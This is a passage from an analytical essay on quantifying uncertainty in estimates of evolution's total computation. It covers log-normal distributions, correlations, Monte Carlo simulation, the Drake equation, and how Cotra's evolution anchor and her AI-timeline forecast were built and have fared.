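He also conceded that the rule does not always apply. If the limits were 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), he would guess a median near 2^(2^50), whereas a log-uniform distribution would put it near 2^(2^99). For numbers that large he would take the logarithm twice, so he chooses the scale by judgment.

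Veedrac's main objection is weaker against a log-uniform distribution for evolution's total computation, because both limits refer to the same past quantity rather than to two different methods. Christiano's condition is harder to meet, though, because someone with a soil survey or a synapse count knows more than two limits, and that knowledge usually makes the middle of the range more likely than the ends. A log-normal is then the better default, or a skewed version of it if the evidence is stronger on one side.

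### Correlated inputs

If two inputs are not independent, the average of ab is no longer zero and the cross terms stay in the formula. JCGM writes them with a correlation coefficient ρ, which runs from −1 to +1. For three logarithms the formula is

σ_total² = σ_1² + σ_2² + σ_3² + 2ρ_12σ_1σ_2 + 2ρ_13σ_1σ_3 + 2ρ_23σ_2σ_3.

A positive correlation means that if one input turns out higher than expected, the other probably will too. The errors then reinforce each other and widen the product's uncertainty range. With a negative correlation, the errors tend to cancel, which narrows the range. If the logarithms are jointly normal, the half-widths of their 90% intervals combine by the same formula as their standard deviations.

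In the example with three inputs of ±1 order, if two of them have a correlation of +0.5, the sum of squares becomes 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and the product has a 90% interval of ±2 orders, a factor of 100 either way. With a correlation of −0.5, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2 and the interval is ±1.4 orders, a factor of 26. If all three inputs are perfectly correlated, the sum is 3 + 6 = 9 and the interval is ±3 orders. Multiplying the extremes together therefore gives a correct 90% interval only when the inputs are perfectly correlated, so that an error in one comes with equally extreme errors in the same direction in the others.

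Correlations often come from a shared source. In JCGM's example, ten 1,000-ohm resistors are all calibrated against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. An error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so their total resistance in series is uncertain by 1 ohm. Adding the uncertainties in quadrature, which treats the errors as independent, would give 0.32 ohms. Two inputs in an estimate of evolution's computation can be correlated in the same way if, say, both depend on one doubtful neuron count.

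When two inputs are correlated because they depend on the same quantity, JCGM recommends making that quantity an input of its own. For example, if the population and the rate of computation both depend on the typical animal's body size, one can give body size a distribution and calculate the other two from it, so that only their separate errors are left to combine as independent. When that is impractical, one has to guess the correlation. OIML notes that engineers sometimes have trouble quantifying it, and suggests repeating the calculation with several trial values.

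### Monte Carlo simulation

Quadrature can be done on a calculator, but it gives a complete answer only when the inputs are multiplied together and their logarithms are normally distributed. Monte Carlo simulation works for nearly any formula and any set of distributions. OIML's procedure, adapted to a 90% interval, is as follows.

1. Write down the formula for the total and give each input a probability distribution. Inputs that are correlated need a joint distribution.
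2. Choose the number of trials. OIML advises at least 10,000 divided by the probability left outside the interval, which is 100,000 trials for a 90% interval.
3. Draw one value at random for each input.
4. Put these values into the formula and record the total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the trials are done.
6. Sort the totals from smallest to largest. The value 5% of the way up the list is the lower end of the 90% interval, the value 95% of the way up is the upper end, and the middle value is the median.

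To sample two log-normal inputs whose logarithms have correlation ρ, one first draws two independent numbers, z_1 and z_2, from a standard normal distribution. The first input uses z_1, and the second uses ρz_1 + √(1 − ρ²)z_2, which is 0.5z_1 + 0.87z_2 when ρ = 0.5. One then multiplies each number by the standard deviation of its input's logarithm, adds the mean of that logarithm and exponentiates the result.

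The random error of the simulation shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so each additional correct digit takes about a hundred times as many trials. This is rarely a problem, because a personal computer can run a million trials of a simple formula in a few seconds. OIML also describes a version that adds batches of trials until the results stabilize.

For a product of log-normal inputs, correlated or not, simulation only reproduces what the formulas give. It becomes necessary when the inputs' logarithms are skewed or have hard limits, because adding standard deviations in quadrature still gives the right standard deviation but no longer gives the ends of the interval. Simulation is also needed when a single correlation coefficient cannot describe how inputs are related, such as when a rate rises with body size up to a point and then levels off.

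Estimates that add quantities, such as the computation of worms and that of insects, also need simulation, because they cannot be turned into a sum of logarithms. The median of the total is generally not the sum of the medians. Suppose the estimates for two groups of animals are independent and have the same median, each with a 90% interval of ±1 order of magnitude. Adding the medians gives twice the median of one group. But the larger contribution alone has a 50% chance of exceeding 2.1 times that median, so the median of the sum must be higher still.

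The distributions in step 1 can be built from published estimates instead of a formula. For the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly drew one at random for every factor and multiplied them. The published estimates of the number of civilisations span 11 orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8. The recombined estimates have a tail of low values spanning more than 30 orders of magnitude, because some draws combine pessimistic figures that no single author had used together. About 30% of the recombined estimates fall below one civilisation per galaxy. This method avoids choosing a shape for each distribution, but it treats disagreement among authors as a measure of uncertainty, so it would understate the uncertainty if they all copied the same number. Drawing each factor separately also assumes that the factors are independent,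 even though Sandberg and colleagues report that the published results seem to depend heavily on whether an author is an optimist or a pessimist.

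## Point estimates compared with probability distributions

Cotra multiplied three best guesses to get 10^41, without any simulation. Whether the product is also a best guess depends on what kind of guess each of the three is.

If each point estimate is the median of a log-normal input, the product of the estimates is the median of the result. This holds even if the inputs are correlated, as long as their logarithms are jointly normal.

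Some people use "best guess" to mean the average, and others use it to mean the most likely value. For a log-normal input with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the average is 14 times the median, and the most likely value, where the probability density peaks, is about 1/200 of the median. Multiplying an average from one survey by the middle of a range from another gives a product that is neither an average nor a median. Cotra's population figure is the logarithmic middle of a range, and her time span has little uncertainty. If her 10^4 FLOP/s is also a middle estimate, then 10^41 is a median, and the true total is as likely to be above it as below it.

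### The mean of a wide distribution

Let s be the standard deviation of the total's base-ten logarithm, in orders of magnitude. The mean of a log-normal exceeds its median by a factor that depends only on s:

mean ÷ median = e^((s ln 10)²/2) = 10^(1.15 s²).

The factor grows very quickly with s because s is squared. The table assumes a log-normal with a median of 10^41 FLOP. Treating Shulman and Bostrom's thirteen orders of magnitude as a 90% interval would give an s of about 4, and the ten orders that their stated inputs support would give about 3. Five orders is the spread Cotra later used for the computation needed for training.

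| s (orders) | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean | Chance that it is below 10^38 | 95th percentile (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% | 4 × 10^42 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1 in 90 | 7% | 2 × 10^44 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^10 | 1 in 3,600 | 16% | 9 × 10^45 |
| 5 | 6 × 10^28 | 1 in 230 million | 27% | 2 × 10^49 |

The mean is so high because errors of equal size on a logarithmic scale are very unequal in FLOP. A total three orders of magnitude above the median exceeds it by 999 times the median, while a total three orders below falls short by less than the median itself. With s = 3, the mean is about 2 × 10^51 FLOP, close to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range after conversion to a total, although the chance of a total at least that high is only 1 in 3,600.

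Half of that mean comes from values more than 20 orders of magnitude above the median, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 400 billion. A simulation with 100,000 trials will almost certainly draw none of them, so its average will typically be around a hundred times too low. Its median and 90% interval would be accurate enough.

The mean also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If a log-uniform and a log-normal distribution have the same median and the same standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the mean is 6,600 times the median for the log-uniform and 2 × 10^10 times the median for the log-normal. Their 90% intervals are almost the same, at ±4.7 orders for the log-uniform and ±4.9 for the log-normal. Two people could therefore agree about nearly everything they have evidence for and still report means that differ by a factor of three million.

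A mean is useful when high and low values average out over many cases, as claims do for an insurer with many similar policies. Evolution on Earth happened once, so there are no other cases over which the amount of computation could average out.

### Thresholds

It is often useful to know whether the total is above or below some level. A reader given only a point estimate of 10^41 might conclude that the total is above 10^38, which is slightly below the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's published range. If s = 1, that conclusion is almost certainly right, because 10^38 is three standard deviations below the median. If s = 5, 10^38 is only 0.6 standard deviations below the median, and the conclusion has a 27% chance of being wrong.

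The same reasoning applies to the use of 10^41 as a ceiling. Karnofsky values the biological comparisons as bounds on when transformative AI will arrive, and a ceiling should be a figure that the true value probably doesn't exceed. A median is a poor choice because the true value has a 50% chance of exceeding it. Someone who wants a ceiling on evolution's total computation with 95% confidence needs the last column of the table, which runs from 4 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^49 FLOP. Whether that figure is also a ceiling on the computation needed for training depends on k, the factor that links the two.

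### The Drake equation

The best-known argument against point estimates concerns the Fermi paradox, the conflict between Drake equation estimates that predict many other civilisations and searches that have found none. In a nine-factor toy example by Sandberg and colleagues, multiplying the midpoints made an empty galaxy seem almost impossible, while drawing each factor at random from its range gave it a 21% chance.

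Both calculations give a mean of 100 civilisations. The mistake is to treat that mean as a known value when calculating the chance of an empty galaxy. For a known expected number N, the chance is about e^-N, which is 3.7 × 10^-44 when N is 100. When N is uncertain, the calculation has to average e^-N over all the values N might take, and nearly all of that average comes from small values of N.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates the difference between a point estimate and a probability distribution with a coin toss. Suppose God tossed a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it came up heads and none if it came up tails. The mean number of civilisations is 5 billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because it would only mean that the coin had come up tails.

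When Sandberg and colleagues recombined published estimates of the seven Drake factors, the expected number of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. 30% of the results were below one civilisation, and about a third of those were below 10^-10, which would make humanity alone in the observable universe. The mean and median don't determine how likely such low values are. A log-normal distribution with the same mean and median would put the chance of a value below 10^-10 at less than one in ten million.

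Sandberg and colleagues also built a model from their own reading of the science, using a measure they called log-uncertainty. This is the number of orders of magnitude that current, well-founded uncertainty about a quantity covers. A log-uncertainty of 3 means that it would be bold to claim the uncertainty covers less than three orders. The measure is a full width with no probability attached, so it must be converted into a distribution before it can be used in calculations. They made most of the factors log-uniform, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29 times the width. For the origin of life, they converted a width of 200 orders into a log-normal with a standard deviation of 50, a quarter of the width. With a log-uncertainty of 10 orders, the chance of a value more than three orders below the median is 20% for a log-uniform distribution and 12% for a log-normal with a standard deviation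 of a quarter of the width.

The model gave a mean of 27 million civilisations, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance of fewer than one. Chrisman and colleagues at Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model and got a median of 1.8 and a 48% chance of fewer than one. They couldn't find out why the results differed, even after reading the original code.

A difference of units seems to explain the discrepancy. The middle half of Lumina's distribution for the origin of life runs from 2 × 10^-15 to 4 × 10^14 events per planet, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 orders of magnitude. The recalculated chance of fewer than one civilisation is 52% with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and 48% with 22. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because either spread is much larger than the few orders of magnitude between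 the central estimate and one civilisation.

Lumina's version also contains an exception to the rule about multiplying medians. The product of the seven medians is 2,000 civilisations, about a thousand times the median of the simulated result. One factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, has a central guess of 0.63. It can rise only to 1 if life arises more easily than expected, but it can fall by dozens of orders of magnitude if life arises less easily. More uncertainty about the origin of life therefore mostly makes an empty galaxy more likely.

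Chrisman and colleagues think the range for the origin of life is too extreme. A milder distribution that averages about 9% lowers the chance of fewer than one civilisation to 23%. That chance is still 10% if life appears on every habitable planet, so the other six factors are uncertain enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising. But the high figures in the original paper depend on its very wide distribution for the origin of life.

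One reader of Lumina's article raised a more basic objection, arguing that Sandberg and colleagues had avoided the dispute. Some scientists had always given low values for the factors, and giving half the probability to each camp would "dissolve" the paradox just as well. Another reader replied that the burden of proof is on people who are sure that no factor is that low. This reply seems right as far as it goes. Distributions show that the silence is not very surprising, but they cannot show which factor is low or why. A third reader pointed out that the calculation ignores our own civilisation's existence, which is some evidence against the lowest values.

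Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, simulate life on nearby planets as it passes through four stages, from no life to a civilisation that sends signals. With one plausible set of values, the chance that Earth would have received a signal from within 500 light years is at most 0.27. Cutting two of the extinction probabilities from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit to 1. If civilisations also keep signalling for 100 years instead of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.43. They conclude that no single choice of values gives a meaningful answer, so they draw 100,000 combinations at random. The median chance of contact stays below 0.42 even when habitable planets are common. They admit that their ranges are arbitrary. They also keep the 500 light years fixed, so the result still depends partly on a point estimate.

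### What carries over to evolution's computation

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, lists three features that make a problem suitable for using probability distributions instead of point estimates. The estimate multiplies conditional probabilities, the uncertainty about them often spans several orders of magnitude, and one possible outcome is radically different from all the others.

The estimate of evolution's computation clearly has the second feature but only part of the first, because it is a product whose factors are not probabilities. The number of worms and the operations per worm can exceed one, so either could be ten times higher than Cotra's figure as easily as ten times lower. The structure of the formula therefore doesn't pull the median below 10^41.

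If anything, the total has less room to fall below Cotra's estimate than to rise above it, because even if worms mattered a thousand times less than she assumed, the computation done by insects and other animals would still count toward the total.

The third feature is missing from the estimate of evolution's computation, because totals of 10^40 and 10^41 FLOP differ only in size, whereas an empty galaxy differs in kind from one with a single civilisation. There is also no paradox to dissolve, since no known observation conflicts with the estimate as the silent sky does in the galaxy case. The effect on thresholds still applies, because any chosen level divides the possible totals into those above it and those below it.

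The asymmetry is reversed for the computation needed, because evolution may have succeeded on Earth by luck. The lower the chance of success, the more reruns are needed, so a long tail of low chances becomes a long tail of high computing requirements. Sandberg and colleagues use a log-uniform distribution from 0.001 to 1 for the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence. As a rough stand-in for the chance that a rerun succeeds, this distribution gives a median of about 30 reruns, which would raise a requirement of 10^41 FLOP to about 3 × 10^42 FLOP.

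It is easy to take the case against means too far, as Bates does when estimating the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. The estimate uses 42 people's answers to a survey about six steps that would lead to that outcome. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Resampling the answers 5,000 times gives a geometric mean of 1.6%, and about half of the draws are below 3%. Bates uses the geometric mean as the best estimate.

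But for a single event, the overall probability is the average of the risk across all the possibilities, which is still 18.7% if the steps are independent. The Drake calculation likewise averages the chance of an empty galaxy over the draws. The right order is to calculate the quantity of interest in every draw and then average the results. The probability that evolution's total is below 10^38 FLOP is therefore the share of draws below that value.

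### Arguments for point estimates

A point estimate is easy to check because anyone can add 16, 21 and 4 and replace any number they doubt. A simulation is harder to check, as Lumina's experience shows, and a unit error in one input can go unnoticed for years because the output still looks reasonable.

Distributions can also make guesses look more precise than they are. Nobody has measured how often worms' nervous systems perform something equivalent to a floating-point operation, so a distribution for that number describes somebody's opinion. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty to criticize models that multiply layers of probabilities. In the usual version of that distinction, risk has known odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty does not, but a simulation represents both with the same kind of distribution.

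*Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, guidance from a regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency, required single-number estimates of health risks and accepted simulations only as an optional addition. It warned that the software treated ignorance as if it were natural variation between people, that information about correlations was seldom available, and that the tails of the output distribution were very sensitive to the shapes of the input distributions.

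But the same guidance describes problems with single numbers. The public tends to focus on the number and overlook an uncertainty that may span several orders of magnitude. When the number is close to the legal limit, whether anyone cleans up the site in effect depends on which assumptions the assessor chose.

EPA's point estimates were also deliberately high. For one group of polluted wells, the official estimate of cancer risk fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of 5,000 simulated values, as intended. A point estimate can serve as a ceiling if its inputs are deliberately set high. Shulman and Bostrom did this for part of their calculation by assuming that every insect had the brain of a fruit fly. Cotra chose middling values, so her estimate has no such margin.

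*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, by the charity recommender GiveWell, reports a different objection to point estimates. GiveWell typically publishes its estimates without ranges, and Noah Haber argued that this exposes it to the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be one whose estimate is too high by chance. Someone who estimated the total computation of twenty groups of animals and kept only the largest estimate would have the same problem.

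*Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* (2022) recommends distributions mainly because they may change the bottom line, and cites the Drake study. Distributions hardly change the central estimate of evolution's computation, so the case for using them here rests on thresholds and ceilings. Anyone making that case must also answer the objection that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, a blog post in favour of full distributions, does not answer this objection, and its author no longer endorses some of the post's arguments.

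Leaving out the spread still involves an arbitrary choice about its size. Sandberg and colleagues hold that point estimates implicitly claim complete certainty. That is unfair to someone who offers 10^41 as a rough median, but it is accurate when someone uses that figure alone to decide whether the total exceeds 10^38, because the calculation then treats the spread as zero.

A rough estimate of s is often enough. If s is between 4 and 6, the chance that the total is below 10^38 is between 23% and 31%. Uncertainty about s matters much more far from the median. The chance of a total below 10^26 is about 1 in 11,000 if s = 4 and 1 in 160 if s = 6, so EPA's warning about tails fully applies there.

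A distribution can be easy to check. If the inputs are log-normal, a median and a standard deviation are enough to specify each one, and readers who want only a point estimate can use the median.

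## How Cotra's 2020 report turned 10^41 into a distribution

Cotra's distribution for the evolution anchor has a median near 10^41 FLOP, but it can't be reconstructed from its median and standard deviation alone. She combined several uncertain inputs into a distribution around the anchor, then multiplied it by a much wider distribution for how much computation AI researchers would need relative to the anchor. The result is a distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, assuming that evolution is the best guide to that amount.

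### The distribution around the anchor

Cotra used distributions instead of single values for the three biological inputs that multiply to 10^41: the length of time, the computation in a nematode's nervous system and the average population. She also included a factor for how much more or less computation a machine-learning architecture needs than a brain of similar ability. She had already made a distribution for this factor to estimate the size of a transformative model.

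The architecture factor doesn't depend on the past, and it would stay just as wide if palaeontologists knew exactly how many worms had lived since the Cambrian. So even before the wide adjustment, the distribution mixes the computation evolution performed with the computation engineers need.

In her account of the construction, Cotra does not state how wide she made the three biological distributions. In a passage about a different anchor, she gives the width of the architecture factor as roughly three orders of magnitude on either side. If that range is a 90% interval, the standard deviation is about 1.8 orders of magnitude.

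The centre of the architecture factor is less clear. When Cotra estimates the size of a transformative model, the comparison with brains raises her central figure from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The same tenfold increase here would put the median near 10^42, but she reports about 10^41 and says she centred the curve exactly on the anchor. She may have recentred the factor, but she does not say so.

Cotra says she had "not investigated these estimates very thoroughly" and that more research could easily improve them. Her inputs are rough and sometimes inconsistent. The report dates the first nervous systems to 600 million years ago but then refers to a billion years of evolution. It also puts the computation of all animals at 10^25 FLOP per second in one place and 3 × 10^24 in another. The shorter time with the higher rate and the longer time with the lower rate both give a total of about 10^41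 FLOP.

### The five-order adjustment

Cotra then multiplied this distribution by a skewed log-normal with a median of about 0 orders of magnitude, a standard deviation of about 5 orders and a left skew. A median of 0 orders is a factor of one, so it leaves the centre roughly where it was. The logarithm of the factor follows a skew-normal distribution, whose density is

f(x) = (2/ω) × φ((x − ξ)/ω) × Φ(α(x − ξ)/ω).

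Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ is its probability of a value below a given point. ξ and ω set the position and width, and α sets the skew. If α is zero, the last term is always one half and the formula reduces to a normal distribution. If α is negative, the curve has a longer tail on the left.

Cotra's text does not give the skew parameter α, but the median and standard deviation limit its effect. With no skew, the 90% interval of the adjustment factor is ±8.2 orders of magnitude. With the strongest possible left skew, it runs from −10.7 to +5.1. If the anchor is fixed at 10^41 FLOP, the adjustment alone therefore gives a lower end between 10^30 and 10^33 FLOP and an upper end between 10^46 and 10^49 FLOP.

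Cotra chose the left skew to express a substantial chance that much less computation than evolution's would be enough, with the probability falling off slowly towards lower amounts. But the factor's median is one, so the requirement is as likely to be above the anchor as below it, however strong the skew is. The skew only affects how far above or below the anchor the requirement might be.

### How much of the spread is biological

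Suppose the three biological inputs together have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, which gives a 90% interval of a factor of about 44 either way. If the adjustment is independent of them, the variances add to 1² + 5² = 26, and the adjustment accounts for 25 of that, or 96%.

Including the architecture factor lowers the shares of both the adjustment and the biological inputs. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude for that factor and tries several values for the biological inputs. The skew does not affect these figures.

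| Standard deviation of the biological inputs (orders) | Standard deviation of the result (orders) | Biology's share of variance | Architecture factor's share | Adjustment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| 1 | 5.4 | 3% | 11% | 85% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 12% | 10% | 77% |
| 3 | 6.1 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

The biological inputs would need a standard deviation of 5.3 orders of magnitude to account for half the variance, which would mean a 90% interval of almost nine orders either side of the estimate. If their standard deviation is 1 order, learning exactly how much computation evolution performed would only reduce the spread of the final curve from 5.4 orders to 5.3.

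So the published curve mostly reflects uncertainty about AI training. Reading it as a distribution of evolution's computation would badly overstate the uncertainty in that quantity. If the biological estimate has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the 95th percentile of the computation performed is about 4 × 10^42 FLOP. The 95th percentile of the adjusted curve is at least a thousand times higher.

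### Choosing the spread first

Cotra used the same standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor, which starts from the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years. For that anchor, the median factor is about 1,000 and the distribution is skewed to the right. She writes that she based the 5 orders on her beliefs about algorithmic progress, the improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less computation. The two anchors, 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, come from very different biological evidence, so their shared spread cannot be a measurement of either.

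Cotra explained the choice further in an online discussion of the draft, where a reader had suggested a standard deviation of 3 to 5 orders of magnitude for how a neural network's computation compares with a brain's. She replied that she found it easier to think about the final spread. Beyond the spread of the anchor itself, she had been "roughly aiming for +- 5 OOM [orders of magnitude] uncertainty" in the computation needed for training. She then divided this between model size and scaling behaviour (how quickly the amount of training data grows with model size), according to which seemed more uncertain.

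Her answer applies most directly to the anchors based on the size of the human brain, which multiply a model's size by the amount of data it needs. The evolution anchor assumes no particular model size and uses no scaling law, so all five orders of magnitude of uncertainty enter as a single factor.

The report describes ±5 as a standard deviation, but it could also be read as a 90% interval. In that case the standard deviation of the adjustment would be about 3 orders of magnitude, and biology's share of the variance in the second row of the table would rise from 3% to 7%, which is still small.

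Starting from the final spread has some advantages. Forecasters who build a distribution from its parts tend to leave out some source of uncertainty, which makes the result too narrow. A forecaster may also have a reasonable sense of how surprising a total would be without knowing how much uncertainty each input contributes. If any split among the inputs would be arbitrary, it's better to say so than to present several made-up widths as independent findings.

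Cotra's other reason for limiting the spread was to keep the anchors roughly distinct. If the brain-based anchors put a lot of weight on very small models, they would overlap with the lifetime anchor, and if they put a lot on very large models, they would overlap with the evolution anchor. Even with the limit, the evolution anchor overlaps with the brain-based ones, and about 30% of its final distribution lies below 10^38 FLOP, the median of the most demanding brain-based anchor.

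A spread chosen in advance has the drawback of not changing with evidence about the inputs. If biologists halved the uncertainty about nematodes, the curve would hardly change. If they discovered that the uncertainty was twice as large as previously thought, someone aiming for a fixed total would have to shrink the adjustment to compensate, even though the discovery had nothing to do with AI. Cotra avoided this problem by adding the five orders of magnitude on top of the biological spread, but she still chose the size of that addition by judgment.

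The estimate may also count the same doubt twice. The architecture factor covers how artificial networks compare with brains, and the adjustment covers how human training methods compare with natural selection. Someone who is too pessimistic about one could easily be too pessimistic about the other. A correlation of 0.5 between them would raise the total standard deviation from 5.4 to 6.2 orders of magnitude.

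The method is defensible for Cotra's purpose, which was to state her own uncertainty about training requirements, but it doesn't work as an estimate of how uncertain evolution's computation is. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, object more generally that the bounds on the parameters are hard to set and sometimes arbitrary. They also note that critics of the anchor rarely distinguish between the computation evolution actually used and the computation people would need to reproduce the result.

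### Why the centre stayed at 10^41

Cotra thought that researchers could do better than evolution, for example by using clearer signals of which candidates are fittest. She had shifted the lifetime anchor up by three orders of magnitude to allow for inefficient human methods, so shifting the evolution anchor down would have been consistent. She considered doing so, but gave several reasons for leaving the centre of the distribution unchanged.

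Cotra left the centre unshifted partly for simplicity, since she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She also suspected that 10^41 might be too low. The estimate leaves out the evolution of the precursors of neurons, and for early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She called her choice "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions.

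Another reason was that the brain-based anchor with the longest horizon already had a median of 10^38 FLOP. In that anchor, a model may have to act for months or years before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Moving the evolution anchor down by more than three orders of magnitude would have placed it below the long-horizon anchor. Cotra found this strange because the evolution hypothesis is meant for people who think our search methods are less efficient than stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Finally, she expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that training would take far more computation than evolution performed. She disagreed, but thought the evolution hypothesis should give their view substantial weight.

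Only the suspicion that 10^41 is too low concerns the computation evolution performed. The fudge offsets a possible underestimate of that quantity against a possible overestimate of k, the ratio of computation needed to computation performed. This is reasonable if the aim is a single figure for training, but it makes the figure hard to update. Suppose someone worked out the missing DNA computation and found that it raised evolution's total to 10^43 FLOP. Moving the curve up by two orders of magnitude would be wrong, because Cotra had already allowed for some omission of this kind by not lowering k.

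### The 10% weight

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight. She started from a 90% chance that evolution's amount of computation or less would be enough, then subtracted the 80% she gave to the long-horizon anchor and all the anchors that require less computation.

The evolution anchor's weight is a small difference between two large probabilities, so it is sensitive to changes in either. Cotra says she could see how someone might put the 80% closer to one third. With her 90% unchanged, that would raise the weight to about 57%. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn lowered the weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

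People also disagree about whether rerunning evolution would be enough. *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, by Jennifer Lin (2022), raises the possibility that the brain depends on some special architecture outside the range of current algorithms. A commenter gave this possibility 5% at most and estimated that Lin gave it about 50% and Cotra about 10%. Lin agreed with that summary. She argued that nobody has a good way to estimate this probability, so it may dominate the discussion. No count of neural operations will persuade people who think the missing ingredient is large.

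The economist David Roodman objected to weighting the anchors at all. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes him as arguing that the anchors all measure the same thing, so Bayesian reasoning would multiply their distributions instead of averaging them. Applied to bell curves of equal width around 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, his rule gives a narrower curve around 10^34, an amount that is unlikely under either anchor. Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will look like, not independent measurements of one number. The commenters seem right. Multiplying is appropriate when each distribution summarizes separate evidence and all of them could be true together, but Cotra built each one on the assumption that its anchor was the best guide.

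The evolution anchor has a 10% weight, so its biological assumptions have very little influence on the final forecast. Assuming ten times as many nematodes would raise the evolution curve by one order of magnitude, but would raise the average logarithm of the combined distribution by only a tenth of an order. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the combined median of the anchors as 10^35 FLOP, six orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

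### How the forecast has fared

To turn the combined distribution into dates, Cotra estimated how fast the available computation would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount required. The result was a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). By 2022, she had moved her own median to about 2040.

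The dates now look too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. She expected effective computation, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

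Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model. By 2019 that amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not optimize for that goal directly. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. John Crox put updated growth figures into Tom Davidson's later extension of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's original model had given transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving before then.

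Training runs grew from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing at the 3.6-fold annual rate that Alexander reports for actual computation, they now use around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, still more than thirteen orders of magnitude below 10^41.

Raw training totals are not quite comparable with Cotra's distribution, which assumes the algorithms of 2020. Multiplying GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP by 10.7 for each of six years gives about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Only about 1% to 4% of the evolution curve lies below that amount, depending on the skew. Anyone who believed the evolution hypothesis in 2020 would therefore have expected no transformative model by now, so the absence of one is little evidence for or against the curve.

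The early arrival of a transformative model would be more informative. If one appeared after a training run equivalent to 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, the requirement would lie far down the lower tail of the evolution curve but close to 10^31, the median of the brain-based anchor with the shortest horizon. That would be a good reason to give the evolution anchor less than 10% of the weight. It would also show that k is tiny, if 10^41 is roughly right for the computation performed. But it would provide no evidence about how many worms there were or how much their neurons computed.

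The evolution anchor had little effect on the forecast's dates, so the poor dates are not evidence against its curve either. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. Hobbhahn had argued a few years earlier that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values. Cotra gave the evolution anchor five orders of magnitude of uncertainty but used a point estimate for the growth rate that turned out to matter most.

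## Which input contributes most of the spread

Cotra did not state how wide she made the uncertainty ranges for her three biological inputs, so we have to set the widths from other evidence to find which input contributes most to the spread. This section covers only the computation evolution performed, so it excludes k and the five-order-of-magnitude adjustment for human engineering.

### Time

The time span has by far the narrowest range of any input. Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom put them at less than a billion. These figures differ by a factor of 1.7, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. If neurons appeared later, at the beginning of the Cambrian about 540 million years ago, the total would fall by only 0.05 orders of magnitude.

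Rounding causes a bigger error than dating does. Cotra writes a billion years as 10^16 seconds, which loses 0.5 orders of magnitude. Even 600 million years loses 0.3 orders when rounded to 10^16 seconds. A range of 0.1 orders either side of about 770 million years covers the whole disagreement over the date, so keeping a second digit would improve the estimate more than settling the date would.

### Population

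Cotra's range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes is equivalent to 10^21, plus or minus one order of magnitude. Recent counts support the middle of that range for the present day.

The best evidence is for soils. In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues compiled microscope counts of nematodes from 6,759 soil samples. They trained a model on these counts and 73 global maps of climate, soil and vegetation to predict the density in every square kilometre. They estimate a total of 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, give or take 15%, which is only 0.06 orders of magnitude.

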